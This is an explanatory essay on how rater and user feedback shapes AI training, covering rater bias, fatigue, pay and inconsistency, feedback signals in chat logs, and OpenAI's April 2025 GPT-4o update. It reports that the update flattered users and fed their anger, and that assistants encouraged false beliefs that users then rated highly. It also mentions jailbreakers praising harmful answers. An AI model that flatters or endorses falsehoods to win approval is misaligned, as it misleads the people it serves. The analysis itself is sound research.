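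The evidence that raters passed their politics on to the models is thin. OpenAI asked its InstructGPT contractors about gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but published nothing about their politics, religion or income. Only three of the 18 who gave a nationality were American, and nobody knows how the Filipino and Bangladeshi contractors would have answered a poll about American politics.

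The contractors also had few chances to express political views. They marked only 7.7% of the requests used to train the reward model as asking for opinions, and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgement. Any political lean they passed on to the model would have had to come mostly from their ratings of stories, summaries and answers to factual questions.

The example answers, the customers' requests and the written rules also changed when the raters came in. For example, the rating form asked whether an answer denigrated a protected class, so a conservative and a liberal filling it in conscientiously would have marked down many of the same answers. Separating the raters' influence from these other changes would require training the same model twice, changing only the raters.

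Later tests found a similar lean in models from many companies, which presumably did not all use the same raters. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 24 chatbots 11 tests of political orientation, and most scored left of centre on most tests. Five models without chatbot training did not lean left, but their answers were too incoherent for a fair comparison.

A political lean can also appear without raters picking the answers they like. *On the Relationship Between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models trained on datasets that distinguish true statements from false ones still tended to score left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. The cause could be the choice of facts in the datasets or something the models had learned before. Both studies date from 2024, so they can't show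 whether the assistants of 2026 lean the same way.

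## Fatigue, time limits and inconsistent ratings

People's backgrounds and opinions change slowly, but the same person may rate the same answers differently from one day to the next. This can happen because the rater is tired, has too little time, or has no settled preference between the answers. Rest helps a tired rater and a longer deadline helps a rushed one, but neither helps a rater with no settled preference.

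The damage to training depends on what raters do when they aren't judging properly. Suppose 73% of careful raters prefer the cautious ibuprofen answer, which gives it a one-point lead in the reward model. If 30% of the pool choose at random, support for that answer falls to 66% and its lead to 0.67 points. If those 30% always pick the shorter, less cautious answer to save reading time, support falls to 51% and the lead almost disappears.

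### Deadlines and pay

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and conducted 15 interviews. Some employers set an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of the workers given these estimates said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. Of all survey respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had not been adequately trained.

Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds of the workers also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. A worker with median pay and hours who also waits three unpaid hours a week effectively earns $13.59 an hour, and one who waits eight earns $11.76. These workers have a reason to accept any task that comes up, including one they don't understand. More than half had at least one other job, so some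 presumably rate answers after a day's work elsewhere.

The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), helped to produce the report and campaigns for better conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that the union had already brought a labour complaint over GlobalLogic, a company that supplies raters to Google. One worker there said GlobalLogic had introduced a new policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay. The union's role doesn't make the report's figures wrong. However, the report's survey recorded what workers thought of their deadlines, not how accurate their ratings were, and some of the workers didn't judge an assistant's answers.

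Varsha Bansal's investigation for The Guardian, reposted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), describes a GlobalLogic rater who worked on several versions of Google's Gemini. About six months after she started, her time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. She had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per answer, sometimes more. If a task has two answers of that length, reading them takes about four minutes, which leaves roughly 11 minutes for checking facts instead of 26. Another rater said she felt pressure to work faster on material about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*.

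Google replied that raters help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, rushed ratings would not train Gemini directly, but they could still lead Google to choose the worse of two versions.

### Professionals on short contracts

Better-paid raters can still be tired. According to 凤凰网, Katya, the copywriter who found work with Mercor, had to agree to install monitoring software on her computer. Her first project stopped abruptly two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. She had been saving for the rent she needed to secure a flat. Mercor's next offer required her to join an online induction on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after signing the contract. Still shaken by losing the first job, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

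This is one person's account, but any contractor whose project could end at any time has a reason to work as many hours as possible while it lasts. Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who has written a book about Venezuelan data workers, argues that gig-style terms are spreading even to doctors and lawyers (Hendrix, 2026, *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*). bianet reports that some of the better-paid workers have full-time jobs and do this work in their off-hours. A lawyer who starts rating after a full day's work knows more law than a general rater but may read less carefully.

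### Agreement over a long project

Few projects publish the time of every rating, but *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) does. In that study, three students, all native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, sorted 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. After a training round, they labelled seven batches of 500 over about ten weeks.

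Agreement among three students labelling tweets fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. This version of kappa sets chance agreement at one in five, so raw agreement between two students fell from about 94% to 68%. The students also gave the same label to more tweets in a row, typically 1.4 or 1.5 at the start and between 1.7 and 1.9 by the last two batches. The increase was steady for two students and weaker for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues describe the longer runs as "autopilot" behaviour, a sign of fatigue.

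The longer runs are weaker evidence of fatigue than they seem, because some repetition happens by chance. If tweets arrive in random order and a share p of them gets each label, the average run length is about

1 / (1 − Σp²)

where Σp² is the sum of the squared shares. In the finished dataset, 15% of tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6. With only two equally common labels, the average would be 2. A few batches with fewer positive tweets could therefore produce runs of 1.8 even if the students were wide awake.

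Working faster did not explain the fall in agreement. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, but mostly early on, while agreement was still high. Agreement dropped most between the fourth and fifth batches, after the pace had levelled off. However, the students set their own pace, so this doesn't show that an employer can safely halve a deadline.

Agreement varied most with timing. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. The researchers link the growing delays to coursework deadlines and the end of the semester. Agreement on the tweets labelled close together may also have been high because the students talked. The software hid their labels from each other, but they labelled 901 tweets almost simultaneously, so they were probably working in the same sessions.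 The delays were also longest in the later batches, so their effect is hard to separate from that of fatigue.

The study had only three raters, and their task was quite unlike comparing an assistant's answers, so it is weak evidence of how quickly contractors tire. A better test would randomly give people 15 or 30 minutes for the same preference comparisons, or compare ratings from the first and fifth hours of a shift. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment. Wen and colleagues' raters approved about two thirds of wrong answers when they had three minutes, but everyone had the same limit, so the result doesn't show how much the limit mattered.

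### Raters who use AI

Some contractors ask an AI model to do the work for them. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. One said colleagues used AI "all the time" and regularly lost their jobs for it. Another, who had been dismissed, said they found no joy in the work and had "needed a little boost".

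OpenAI's contractors also review each other's work. Their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable and tell them to look for an overall pattern instead. Suspicious signs include repetitive wording, too many dashes and very fast completion. Reviewers must not tell a rater why they suspect AI use, because that would make it easier to hide. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, says its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes confirmed violators.

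Cox does not estimate how many raters use AI, and dismissals include only the raters whom reviewers caught. Most signs of AI use appear in written comments. Reviewers are least likely to notice it in preference comparisons, because someone who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks on it leaves no suspicious wording.

Filtering by agreement could make this worse. Suppose two of three raters paste the answers into the same chatbot while the third reads them. The chatbot will probably choose the same answer both times. If the third rater disagrees, a majority vote discards the only human judgement, and the reward model is trained on the chatbot's choice.

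A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. Deliberate reversal distorts the average twice as much as random clicking. If 73% of raters would choose the cautious answer, a rater who clicks at random chooses it 50% of the time, and one who reverses their preferences chooses it 27% of the time. As the contractor acknowledged, one saboteur among hundreds of raters would have little effect.

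### Raters with no settled preference

A rested, honest rater with plenty of time can still give contradictory answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that AI developers focus too much on how to combine ratings and too little on whether the ratings express preferences at all. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to political questions changed almost at random when interviewers asked again months later.

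Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response and illustrate them with scores out of 100 from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people talked with models and rated the answers. In each example, one person scored the same answer more than once.

| Type of response | Meaning | Example and scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
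| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, and different considerations come to mind each time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the answer or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeats the user's question: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, which may still be forming | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

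Each type needs a different response from the developer. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, and improve the question when raters construct their preferences. Artifacts need a clearer task or better screening, and only genuine preferences should count fully in training. Letting people decline to answer may also help. Android Authority quotes a former instruction telling Google's contractors to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)".

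To find contradictions, the researchers used a language model to measure how similar prompts were in meaning, then looked for people who had rated two similar prompts. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of pairs (136 of 683) were inconsistent, compared with 36% (240 of 673) in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful various requests were.

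### Similar prompts with real differences

Both rates overstate how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same prompt and the same answer. In the rest, people were nearly always scoring different answers to one prompt, and may have had good reason to score them differently. An appendix gives a much higher rate, 55% of 43,933 pairs, at the same similarity threshold. PRISM participants scored several models on the same prompt, so many of these pairs probably also involve different answers.

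The 44 cases in the table are stricter comparisons because the prompt, answer and model were identical. But Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because the scores differed, and they don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores. The table therefore shows the types of contradiction but not how common contradictions are. A single greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 also produces three pairs, so one person may account for three of the 25 non-attitudes.

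The researchers also had to guess when someone had no preference. They classified a case as a non-attitude mainly when they could think of no plausible reason to prefer one score over another. All 25 non-attitudes involved greetings, other small talk or factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, which the researchers consider the most important subject for alignment, and none of those four was a non-attitude. Inconsistent ratings of greetings waste money, but they don't show that people lack real views on politics or safety.

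The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of those pairs differed in ways that should affect the score. For example, one prompt asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat than the other. In about 106 of the 240 pairs of ratings counted as inconsistent, the rater had scored the worse prompt clearly higher, as the researchers expected.

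The other three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and in 17% of cases one person's scores differed by more than 30 points. Two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems averaged 80 and 65, but the higher-scoring one mentioned "ignoring alarms", which many raters may have seen as a real difference. Two questions about reverse-engineering software are better evidence of inconsistency. They averaged 48 and 49, but 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart.

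People also judge the same answers inconsistently when they see them again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their comparisons of answers to requests from their own ChatGPT histories. They chose the same answer in 34 of 46 comparisons (74%) where they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better. Some of the changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other answer. The sample is small, but it suggests that even people who know what they wanted from a request often have no firm preference between two similar answers.

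### Removing inconsistent raters

The most striking claim in the paper is that leaving out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. This result does not use the pairs of similar prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from a random set of that rater's scores

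A ratio near 0 means that a person scores prompts on the same theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means that the theme makes no difference. The researchers treat low ratios as a sign of stable preferences. But a theme can contain both mild and dangerous requests, so a rater with a high ratio could be more careful than one with a low ratio. Someone who gives every prompt about drugs 90 and every prompt about privacy 20 has a ratio of 0, while someone who gives a low score to a question about avoiding an overdose and a high one to a request for help poisoning a person may have a ratio near 1.

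The researchers then simulated panels of five raters, drawing some from all the raters and others from only the more consistent half. Using the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. If the 17 prompts are the 18.6%, the 11 are about 12%, so much of the effect may come from halving the pool in any way. A random half would have been a useful comparison, but the paper does not report one.

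Removing inconsistent raters also changes the opinions in the pool. The consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the inconsistent half. If the halves contribute equally, removing the inconsistent one raises the overall average by about 6.6 points, not the 13.2 that Ghafouri and colleagues attribute to filtering. An assistant trained on the remaining ratings would probably refuse more requests. A developer who checked only the pool's demographics might miss the change, because raters' age, gender, politics and other recorded traits were poor predictors of inconsistency.

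Ghafouri and colleagues say they have not tested whether filtering produces a better reward model. In OpenAI's summarization project, leaving out raters with poor agreement did not help. A safer use of their method is to find prompts that produce erratic scores and rewrite or drop them, without removing any raters.

### Checks available for each group

Contractors are the easiest group to check because their employer decides what they see and can repeat a comparison they have already judged. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others between an item and its repeat. In their example, five people each give 2,000 ratings at $0.50 apiece, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

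Their claim that 15 to 20 repeats per person are enough for a reliable estimate is optimistic. For a rater who is consistent 70% of the time, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points with 20 repeats and nine with the 100 repeats in the budget example. Some studies use far fewer. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) relied on five repeated questions, so one changed answer moved a rater's score by 20 points.

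Repeated items won't catch a rater who always chooses the longer answer, and may not catch one who relies on a chatbot, so employers also plant questions with known answers. In *Play Favorites* (2025), the researchers inserted deliberately damaged answers and removed raters who repeatedly failed to mark them down. Other raters then redid the work. The researchers also compared the ratings with those of a more experienced team on 210 items.

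According to Cox (2026) in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, OpenAI's contractors must write down what they think the user wants before they rate the answers. This helps reviewers spot misreadings that would otherwise look like differences in taste. Employers can also test whether their instructions cause inconsistent ratings. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewording the guidelines lowered agreement between raters (kappa) from 0.81 to 0.72, although the raters confirmed that the task was the same.

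Developers can run the same checks on domain experts, but at a higher price. If a comparison takes 15 minutes, 20 repeats by a physicist paid $170 an hour cost $850. Asking an expert to write the same rubric twice is less useful, because someone who spent hours on the first version will remember it. Developers would learn more by asking a second expert to write a rubric for the same request.

Users choose their own requests, usually see an answer once and have no obligation to rate it. A company can't dismiss them for careless clicks, and asking them to judge the same answer again would annoy them. The company can pay a sample of users to repeat their ratings, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, but people who sign up for a paid study may take more care than users who click a thumbs-up mid-conversation.

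## What users' reactions in conversation logs contain

A company can't test its users as it tests contractors, but it can record how they react to answers they wanted for their own purposes. These reactions can reflect the quality of the answer, but they can also have other causes.

### Signals a product can record

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used the company's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. They sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations and rated about 200 of the answers. Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can hold down a message and add a heart, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports how often they do. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on rephrasing and leaving, from interviews with 16 people about what they do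 when a chatbot's answer disappoints them.

| Signal | Who gives it | How often | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Users willing to interrupt their task | 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations among Google developers | A view of the whole conversation, not the last answer |
| Heart | Meta AI users who hold down a message | About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages | A friendly goodbye |
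| Choice between two answers | Users whom the company shows two answers | Only when the company asks | A random click to get on with the conversation |
| Correction | Users who notice a fault and can describe it | About 7% of developers' messages had a negative tone, including many corrections | A mistake by the user, or a new wish |
| Rephrasing | Users who would rather retry than explain | 8 of the 16 people interviewed | An unclear first request |
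| Request for clarification | Users who doubt or don't follow the answer | Part of the same 7% if it sounds dissatisfied | Curiosity about a good answer |
| Leaving | Everyone, sooner or later | A third of developers' conversations had only one message | A perfect answer or a hopeless one |

The hardest signal to interpret is a user leaving the conversation. One person told Sharma, Zhang and colleagues that they had accepted a poor answer and fixed it by hand because it was "faster to do it myself than to keep prompting". In a log, that conversation could look the same as one with a satisfied user.

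Because so few developers pressed a button, Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the tone of every follow-up message. The model labelled 7% negative and 1% positive, about 13 times as many reactions as the buttons recorded. Two researchers checked 50 messages in each category and agreed with the model on 85% of the negative ones, 75% of the neutral ones and 69% of the positive ones. If they picked the neutral messages by the model's label, as seems likely, a quarter of the messages labelled neutral would contain a reaction. Those would make up about 19% of all messages, more than the model found in total.

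Tone also depends on the product. The developers' messages were seven times as likely to be negative as positive. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, which applied a similar classifier, found that by July 2025 satisfied replies were more than four times as common as dissatisfied ones. People may thank a chatbot after a personal conversation but move on when their code works. These classifications are hard to check. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports low agreement (a kappa of 0.13) when human annotators judged the same qualities in a sample of conversations.

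### Who responds

Users who give feedback are not a random sample of all users. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022), a study of online reviews, describes the well-known tendency of people with very good or very bad experiences to post ratings more often. With chatbots, some users don't know they can give feedback. All five inexperienced users interviewed for *Feedback by Design* said either that they hadn't known it was possible or that ChatGPT had never asked for it.

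Users give much more feedback when they are asked for it. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a small clinical trial of an AI tool for analysing genomes, in which participants had agreed to give feedback and submitted 96 reports for 111 conversations. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues also built a version of the ChatGPT interface that helps people explain what is wrong, and the 20 people who tried it gave more and better feedback than with the ordinary interface.

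Low response rates do more harm because users react to some kinds of answers more often than others. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often add one as they say goodbye. Suppose 10,000 people receive each of the two ibuprofen answers. The cautious answer satisfies 90% of them and the friendly one 80%. In both groups, 3% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. Only 0.5% of users satisfied with the cautious answer press thumbs-up, but 1.5% of those satisfied with the friendly answer do so because of its warmth. The cautious answer then gets 45 thumbs up and 30 down, or 60% positive, while the friendly answer gets 120 up and 60 down, or 67% positive, even though it satisfied fewer people.

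The people who respond can also change over time. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. Signs that users were vulnerable became more common, but the researchers could not tell whether users had changed or only the mix of people giving ratings. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will complain about them, and emotional conversations will make up a larger share of the ratings.

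Users' reactions are somewhat correlated with whether they come back. At Meta, new users whose share of first-day messages that received hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. That is the difference between a 50% and a 52% chance of returning. People who already like the product may both add more hearts and return more often, so hearts may not be a good measure of the quality of the answers.

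### Learning from praise and complaints

Written reactions contain more information than a button press, because users may say what was wrong. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether this information improves a model. They used two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, where people mostly test models, and WildChat from a free service whose users agreed to share their conversations.

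The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They separated praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out a fault, pointing out a fault and saying how to correct it, and asking for clarification. Two researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations, and their agreement on the full set of categories was a kappa of 0.60.

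It is unclear how common such feedback is, and the paper's own figures conflict. In one table, 83% of the follow-up messages contain it, while the scores for an automatic detector imply about a quarter. The sample also over-represents feedback, because the LMSYS conversations came from a set that earlier researchers had labelled for it. In a much larger dataset cited by Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, only 3.89% of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained any feedback.

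Training on users' praise could reward a model for breaking its safety rules. In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In LMSYS they were also the least specific and least demanding, and many were attempts at jailbreaking, or talking a model out of its safety rules. Users praised the model to encourage it to continue. Liu and colleagues reproduce a real conversation in which someone does this after receiving harmful answers.

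For the main experiment, the researchers therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to 20,000 requests and trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the results. In one version GPT-4o-mini saw only the request, and in another it also saw the original answer and the user's complaint. They compared these with a method that skips the rewriting and simply makes praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. GPT-4 then marked the trained models on the short questions of MT-Bench and on 500 longer and harder questions from WildBench. These are the scores after training on WildChat:

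| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised answers up, criticised answers down | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

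Using the complaints gave the best results on the short questions, but on the hard ones it gave worse results than ignoring them. With LMSYS data, using the complaints helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again hurt both models on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows the requests less closely.

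A simpler explanation may be that GPT-4o-mini, which also had to find the complaints, detected them poorly. Only 30% of the messages it marked as complaints were complaints according to the researchers' labels. The published scores imply that about 21% of all messages were complaints, so picking messages at random would have worked nearly as well. Many of the answers were probably rewritten to address complaints that users hadn't made. The experiment shows that automatically extracted feedback can be too noisy to help, but it is much weaker evidence about the value of real complaints.

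### The dispute over evaluation

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They also wrote the earlier paper whose categories Liu and colleagues adopted. In the new study, a model revised a criticised answer twice, once with the user's complaint and once without it. A second model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, then judged whether each revision addressed the complaint and, in a separate test, which revision was better.

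| Results on 1,000 real complaints | Large model (Gemini-3-Flash) | Small model (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the problem without seeing the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Fixed the problem after seeing the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Cases where only the second revision fixed it | 215 | 274 |
| Judge preferred the fixed answer in those cases | 34% | 54% |
| Judge preferred the unfixed answer in those cases | 63% | 41% |

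The higher fix rates are not surprising, since the model marked the revisions against the same complaint that one of them was written to address. The marking is also doubtful, because when people checked 65 of the real cases, their verdicts on whether the problem was fixed agreed only weakly with the model's (kappa = 0.24). Some of the 215 "fixed" answers may therefore not have been fixed, and some of the users' complaints may have been wrong, so the judge may have been right to prefer the alternative in those cases.

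A second experiment supports the criticism of LLM judges more strongly. The researchers planted errors in good answers to technical questions, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. In this experiment, human checks of the fixes agreed well with the model's (kappa of 0.81). Complaints raised the large model's fix rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 49% to 81%. In 205 cases the large model corrected the error only when it saw the complaint, and in 39% of those cases the judge still preferred the uncorrected answer.

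The same judge chose the original answer over the damaged one at least 96% of the time when the planted error was the only difference. It may miss an error when the answers also differ in style and detail, although the 205 cases were probably harder than average. LLM judges' preferences were already a doubtful standard because, in MultiPref, they were closer to the preferences of crowd workers than to those of experts.

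Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to compare new answers that took account of a user's complaint with new answers that did not. On LMSYS, the answers that took account of it won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint and 19% when it wasn't. If a user's second message asks for axis labels on a chart, a judge who sees only the first message has no reason to value the labels.

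The planted errors also suggest how useful a thumbs-down is. Telling the large model only that its answer was wrong raised its fix rate by 3 percentage points, compared with 9 when the complaint explained the correction. For the small model, the increases were 10 and 32 points.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model on this feedback. They show that a complaint helps a model fix the answer that prompted it, and they expect the benefit to carry over to training. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to train a model on accurately identified complaints and have the results judged by the people who know what they wanted or by experts who can check the facts.

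### Complaints that apply to one person

A genuine complaint may still be poor training data for a model that everyone shares. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used a language model to classify whether each complaint should apply to every future user who asks the same question, and only 47.9% passed. A human reviewer checked 165 of these classifications and agreed with 86%. The fix rates for real complaints come only from those that passed this filter.

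Training on the other half could make answers worse for most people. Suppose 5% of the people who ask for a pasta recipe are vegan, and they complain when the recipe contains cheese. The other 95% are content and say nothing. The only complaints in the log then come from vegans, and a model trained on those complaints would learn to leave out the cheese for everyone.

The assistant can still act on such complaints for the rest of the conversation or remember them for that user. If many people add a dietary requirement after receiving a recipe, the company could also train the shared model to ask about diet before suggesting one.

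### Estimating attentiveness without test questions

When a product shows two answers and asks which is better, some users will click at random. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to identify them from a record of each user's choices, without planted questions or repeated items:

1. For every request, take one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model.
2. Have staff judge a few dozen pairs to estimate μ, the share of pairs in which a careful person prefers the stronger model's answer.
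3. Count how often each user picks the stronger model.
4. Estimate each user's attentiveness, η, which runs from 0 for someone who always clicks at random to 1 for someone who always chooses carefully.
5. Train only on the choices of users who are probably attentive.

The fourth step relies on this formula:

P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Suppose μ is 0.8 and there are only two kinds of user. Attentive users (η = 1) pick the stronger model 80% of the time, and casual users (η = 0) pick it 50% of the time. Start by assuming that half of all users are attentive. Anna picks the stronger model in 16 of 20 comparisons. That record is 47 times as likely from an attentive user as from a casual one:

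(0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴) / 0.5²⁰ = 47

The probability that Anna is attentive is therefore 47/48, or 98%. The same calculation gives 42% for Ben, who picks the stronger model 13 times, and 1% for Carla, who picks it 10 times. The average of the three, 47%, replaces the initial guess of one half, and the calculation repeats until the estimate stops changing. The full method can estimate the levels of attentiveness in the same way.

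Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. A reward model supplied the careful choices, and the rest were random. Dropping the 20% of users who seemed least attentive raised the trained model's win rate against the untrained one by one to six percentage points. The method works only when the two answers differ enough in quality. When both came from the same model, filtering made no difference, although knowing exactly which users were attentive would have raised the win rate from 59% to 67%.

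The simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes, but real ones may not. A user who likes short answers might carefully choose the weaker model in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the method would classify them as casual. Like filtering contractors by agreement, the method can remove unusual tastes along with careless clicks. The simulations also assume that the stronger model has the same advantage with every user, although Cai and Li suggest grouping users when their requests differ. To use the method, a company would have to keep showing people answers from a model it knows is worse, often enough to collect perhaps 20 choices from each person.

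### Errors that users do not notice

Attentive users can still prefer a wrong answer. Cai and Li call users "the best experts in judging the responses to their own queries", which is reasonable when judging whether a response gives users what they wanted, but not whether it is true. Several people told Sharma, Zhang and colleagues that they skip checks when short of time, and one described reading an answer as "more of a gut check". An employer can at least require contractors to look up facts and test whether they do.

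Users' ratings of Claude depend on whether they have realised that something went wrong. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used a language model to find conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, with the assistant's encouragement. Users gave these conversations a larger share of thumbs up than average, so a system trained on user approval could learn to encourage such beliefs. The share of thumbs up was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice, for example by sending a message it had written, and said they regretted it. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they don't show which answer users liked, and the researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a more accurate reply.

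How soon users discover a mistake depends on the task. A developer may find out within minutes that a program does not run and complain in the same conversation. Someone who takes ibuprofen on a model's bad advice may not connect a later rise in blood pressure with that advice, and any thumbs-up they gave the answer will stay in the log.

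## Systems trained on user feedback

When a company trains a model on feedback from its user logs, a thumbs-up for bad advice rewards the model for giving more of it. Random ratings partly cancel out, but a preference that many users share, such as a liking for praise, keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

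OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and attributed the problem to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's longer post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its chat models with several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

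Changes to a reward that look harmless individually can add up. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a frank one, and two changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.3 points. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.2 points, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, and reinforcement learning then makes flattery more common.

Results from OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use. But thumbs ratings had also helped to train the model, so the test probably shared any bias in the reward.

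Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said the update felt slightly off. The company weighed their concerns against the good metrics and released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI then changed how it approves models, so that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a launch even when A/B tests look good. The company added sycophancy tests, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an extra trial phase for users who volunteer to give feedback. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but didn't explain how it would measure that.

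### What caused the flattery

OpenAI's accounts show that it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that test users liked the result, and that it launched the update despite some testers' doubts, but not that the reward caused the flattery. OpenAI says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. Testing whether the reward caused it would require training the same update without the reward, and OpenAI has published no such comparison.

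Some evidence suggests that the problem started earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises an investigation by The New York Times, which found that the restored March version also had sycophancy problems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was already receiving emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. A reward added in April can't explain those emails. Earlier versions may also have learned from users' ratings, but OpenAI is unclear about this. In its first explanation, it described thumbs ratings as a normal part of training, but in the longer one it presented the reward as an addition.

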